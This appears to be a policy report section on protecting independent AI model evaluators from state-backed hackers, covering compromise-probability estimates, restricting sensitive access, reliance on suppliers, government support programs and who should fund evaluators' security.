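A developer that gives eight evaluators access to a model creates eight places where a state could look for a key. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of a compromise in a year. Each then has a 95% chance of avoiding one, and if the eight risks are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95^8, or about 66%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

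1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%.

The 5% is only an illustration. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the yearly risk, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Yearly risk for each evaluator | 4 evaluators | 8 evaluators | 15 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 54% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 79% |

Shorter access periods reduce the risk to keys. If each of the eight evaluators holds a key for three weeks a year, and a break-in is equally likely at any time, the chance of a compromise while a key is active falls from 34% to about 2.3%. With 12 weeks each, the chance is about 9%.

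But a state can break in months earlier and wait for the key to arrive, so the true risk is higher than these figures. Short access also doesn't protect transcripts that stay on a server all year, so the evaluator has to delete them or move them to storage that its office network can't reach.

The risks aren't independent, because evaluators use many of the same suppliers. In the extreme case, any compromise would come through one shared supplier and affect all eight evaluators. The chance of at least one compromise in a year would then be only 5%, but the expected number of compromised evaluators would still be 0.4 a year, the same as if the risks were independent.

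An attacker can also choose the weakest evaluator, which the calculation doesn't include. If one evaluator had a 20% risk and the other seven had 3% each, the combined risk would be about 35%. Halving the weak evaluator's risk would reduce it to about 27%. A developer could therefore reduce the combined risk more by helping its weakest evaluator than by demanding slightly better security from all of them.

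Having fewer evaluators would lower the risk, but fewer people would check the model. It makes more sense to keep all eight and give the most sensitive access only to those that need it. If two of them held keys to the version without safeguards, the yearly chance of losing a key would be about 10% under the original assumptions.

### Keeping valuable material away from evaluators

If an evaluator can't keep state attackers out of its systems, the simplest remedy is to avoid giving it anything a state would spend much to get. Its staff could do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices and leave the files there.

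Protection against state-level attackers is sensible for model weights, training methods and long-term access to a model with dangerous abilities and no safeguards, because a state could use these for years or do serious harm with them quickly. It is excessive for a short test of a model with its normal safeguards on. The public may get the same model a few weeks later, so an intelligence service would gain little by risking a valuable zero-day exploit to reach it early.

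The staff will still remember what they saw there, so foreign intelligence services may try to get it from them. RAND lists 44 ways for an attacker to obtain a developer's technical secrets. The evaluator should tell staff how foreign services approach people and give them a confidential contact. An employee who reports a threat against a relative needs help, and employees may stay silent if they expect to lose access for reporting one.

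The developer may also fail to stop a state. Keeping the material only with the developer still gives the state fewer organizations to attack, and usually means a larger security team protects it.

### Relying on cloud providers and security firms

A small evaluator can rent much better security than it could build. Large cloud providers have specialists who guard their data centers and repair their systems at all hours. An outside security firm can also test the evaluator's defenses by attacking them, as Calif does for METR.

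Suppliers don't make the evaluator safe from a state, though. The think tank's security firm repeatedly removed the hackers but couldn't keep them out, and they last got in through a supplier's software. Hackers also breached FireEye, which sold protection against such groups.

Cloud customers also remain responsible for their own settings, and a customer can leave a database open to the internet however well the provider guards its building. UK AISI used several leading AI models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its cloud platform. In two weeks, its staff found and fixed several real problems.

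Evaluators are well placed to copy this exercise because developers often give them free credits and early access to capable models, but they need the developer's permission to use that access for their own defense. They should run the search on a copy of their systems that contains no real keys or transcripts, so the model can't damage or expose anything important.

An evaluator that relies on suppliers should plan for one of them to fail. For example, it can store its logs with a different company from the one that hosts its servers. It should also know how to cancel every developer's key when its login system is down.

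This approach is good enough for most evaluations that use an API. It stops most criminals and makes a state work harder, but a developer shouldn't rely on it alone to protect material that a state would pursue for years.

### What governments offer

Governments can get information that no security firm can, including intelligence about which organizations a foreign service plans to attack. Early warning of an attack might be the most useful help a small evaluator could get, but most of the help that governments offer openly is more basic.

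The UK's free services for small organizations include the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit, which the technology news site DIGIT describes as a personalized guide to basic measures. The NCSC also has services for "high-risk individuals", whose work gives them access to information that could interest a foreign state. The groups it names include people in politics, academia, journalism and law. An evaluator's researchers seem to fit the description, but the NCSC doesn't name AI evaluators.

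The US agency CISA published guidance for civil society groups in May 2024 with the FBI, the NCSC and other agencies. It also collected free tools and volunteer programs for what it calls high-risk communities. Stronger help tends to go to defense contractors and infrastructure operators.

| Help | Intended for | Could an evaluator get it? |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC Cyber Action Toolkit | Sole traders and small organizations in the UK | Yes, if it is in the UK |
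| NCSC Early Warning, which alerts members to signs of an attack | UK organizations | Yes, if it is in the UK |
| Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate for basic controls | Any organization that pays for an assessment | Yes |
| NCSC services for high-risk individuals | People whose work could interest a foreign state | Unclear |
| CISA's 2024 guidance and list of free tools | Civil society groups at high risk | The guidance is public; a nonprofit has the best claim to the other help |
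| Free security services from the US National Security Agency | Companies that do defense work | Only with a qualifying contract |
| Free AI scanning from Wiz, a Google subsidiary | Infrastructure operators | Probably not |

A web search found no statement from either government about whether AI evaluators qualify for the more selective programs. An evaluator should ask whether it qualifies before it needs them. Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* that any infrastructure operator may apply for the scanning service. But Google owns Wiz, so a scan would be awkward for an evaluator that tests Google's models, even if Wiz accepted its application.

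None of these programs would be likely to stop a determined intelligence service. UK AISI, which is part of the government and has the NCSC's help, gets much closer support than a nonprofit could expect, but on October 1 it reported that it still had security work to do. Government backing doesn't guarantee protection, since the SolarWinds hackers apparently also targeted the US Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security.

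At modest cost, governments could also name evaluators of frontier models as a high-risk group, give each one a contact at the national cybersecurity agency, and warn it when they learn of a planned attack. They should promise in writing not to use this help to see or influence unpublished findings. Otherwise, a foreign developer might refuse to work with the evaluator, and readers might doubt its reports on models that the government uses.

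### Who pays for stronger security

Security has large fixed costs, so it takes up a larger share of a small organization's budget. Suppose two security specialists cost a total of $600,000 a year, in line with the salaries Goodfire has advertised, and an evaluator's other costs are $200,000 per staff member.

| Evaluator's size | Other yearly costs | Two security specialists add |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people | $1 million | 60% |
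| 20 people | $4 million | 15% |
| 100 people | $20 million | 3% |

These figures are illustrative, but other salaries would show a similar pattern. METR has raised enough money to hire such staff, but a group of five researchers probably couldn't hire them, even if it had a better test than anyone else. The NCSC has warned of a growing divide between organizations that can afford to defend themselves against AI-driven attacks and those that can't, according to Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*.

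Developers are the obvious source of money, because they benefit from the tests and strict security requirements mainly protect their property. They already give evaluators model credits, devices and sometimes fees. But an evaluator that needs a developer's money to pay its security staff would find it harder to publish a damaging report about that developer. If the developer withdrew its funding, the evaluator could lose the security that its other clients require, and with it access to their models.

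A web search found no study of how developer funding for security affects evaluators' findings, so the size of this problem is unknown. A few contract terms would reduce it. The developer could commit the money for several years, with no right to cancel because of a finding, and the evaluator could publish the amount. It would be better for several developers to pay into a common fund, with independent trustees choosing the recipients, so that no single company could punish an evaluator by cutting its budget.

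Philanthropic funders could pay for security without having a stake in the test results, though they may prefer to fund research because it produces results they can show. A funder that supports several evaluators could pay for one security team for all of them. If five evaluators with 20 staff each shared two specialists, each evaluator would pay $120,000, or 3% of its other costs. The shared team would become a target, so its members shouldn't have standing access to any evaluator's keys or transcripts.

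A high security standard can also exclude critics. If a developer required every evaluator to withstand an attack by a state, no small organization could qualify, and the developer could reject a critical one on security grounds without mentioning its opinions. Hurel and colleagues observe that developers already restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need to do their work well.

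Security requirements that rise with the sensitivity of access would leave room for new evaluators. A new group could start with public models, which need only ordinary office security, and publish its methods. It could then test an unreleased model with safeguards on, using a laptop and a hosted environment from the developer. It would need its own security staff only when it wanted to hold more dangerous material itself, and by then it would have a record to show funders.
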